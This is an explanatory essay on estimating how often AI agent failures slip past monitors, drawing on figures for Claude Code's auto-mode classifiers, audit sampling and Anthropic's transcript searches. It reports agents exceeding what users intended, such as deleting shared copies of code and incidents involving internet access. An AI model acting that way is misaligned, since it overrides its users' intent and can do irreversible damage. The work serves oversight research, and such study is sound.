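Lowering the false-positive rate usually means missing more failures. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents took more initiative than their users intended, for example by deleting shared copies of code after misreading an instruction. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses classifiers to block such actions. According to Anthropic's figures, repeated by the blog gu-log (2026), the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but the share of overeager actions the system missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

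So auto mode also catches 83% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than in the example. But these rates apply to single actions, and a session can contain hundreds, so the share of sessions with a false alarm would be higher.

The 83% is also uncertain because it rests on only 52 overeager actions. Even for actions of the same kind, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. Results can also differ greatly between failures. When Anthropic tested auto mode on three of its cybersecurity incidents, auto mode would have blocked 66% of the actions in one, 55% in another and only 7% in the third, perhaps because the third incident looked so much like an ordinary security exercise.

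### Estimating what the monitor missed

In ordinary use, people learn about the failures that a monitor flags or a user complains about. They don't learn how many others occurred. The share of flagged sessions, f, depends on the true share of failures, π, the detection rate, d, and the false-positive rate, a:

f = dπ + a(1 − π), and therefore π = (f − a) / (d − a).

Suppose a judge flags 1.8% of sessions. If it catches half of the failures and never raises a false alarm, the true failure rate is 3.6%. If it catches 90% of them and has a false-positive rate of 1%, the true failure rate is 0.9%. We can't tell which is right from the flagged sessions alone. In the example above, the share of correct alarms would change from 23% to 38% if the true failure rate were 3.6%, or to 13% if it were 0.9%.

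Users' complaints have a similar gap. Tang and colleagues' data leave out every case in which a developer fixed the code without complaining or never noticed the problem. The logs showed how a failure was resolved in only 9% of cases. In 91% of those, the agent corrected its work after the developer objected, and in 3% it did so unprompted. Agents that work for hours without anyone watching will receive fewer objections, so their logs may show fewer failures even if the agents behave worse.

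Random audits can estimate how many reported failures are false and how many real ones are missed. Tang and colleagues had a language model extract possible failures, and a second pass kept only 54% of them as supported by the conversation. To measure precision, two experts checked a random sample of 200 remaining cases and judged 93% to be real. To look for missed failures, annotators read 30 whole sessions and rated the coverage at 1.77 out of 2 on average, but this check covered only failures to which a developer had objected.

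Estimating how many rare failures a monitor misses requires a large audit. Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 10,000 sessions and reviewers confirm that 150 of them are failures. The reviewers then read a random 300 of the other 9,800 sessions and find no failures. A failure rate of 1% among the unflagged sessions would still produce this result about 5% of the time. At that rate, the monitor would have missed 98 failures and detected only 150 of 248, or about 60%.

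Anthropic's own search shows how failures can go unnoticed. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, staff gathering material for an outside investigation came across transcripts the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it found. This search found all four incidents again and no others as serious. Four known cases are a small test, however, since a search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

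Delayed outcomes can reveal failures that neither the transcript nor the user shows. SWE-chat links each session to the code that the developer eventually saved. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code written by agents was kept. Of the rest, agents rewrote some and developers deleted or changed most. Discarded code is only a rough sign of failure, since a developer may have changed plans.

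Code that developers keep is not necessarily good, either. In sessions where the agent wrote almost all of the saved code, developers kept a larger share (65%) of what it wrote. But an automatic security scan found about 3.8 times as many new vulnerabilities per saved line in these sessions as in code that people wrote themselves. Developers may have kept more because the code was better suited to the task, or because they examined it less closely.

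For an agent that handles refunds, the equivalent check is whether the money arrived. This comes too late to prevent a failure, but the company can then check whether its monitor raised an alarm during the session. If it makes both checks for a random sample of all sessions, including those without alarms or complaints, it can estimate how many such failures the monitor misses.
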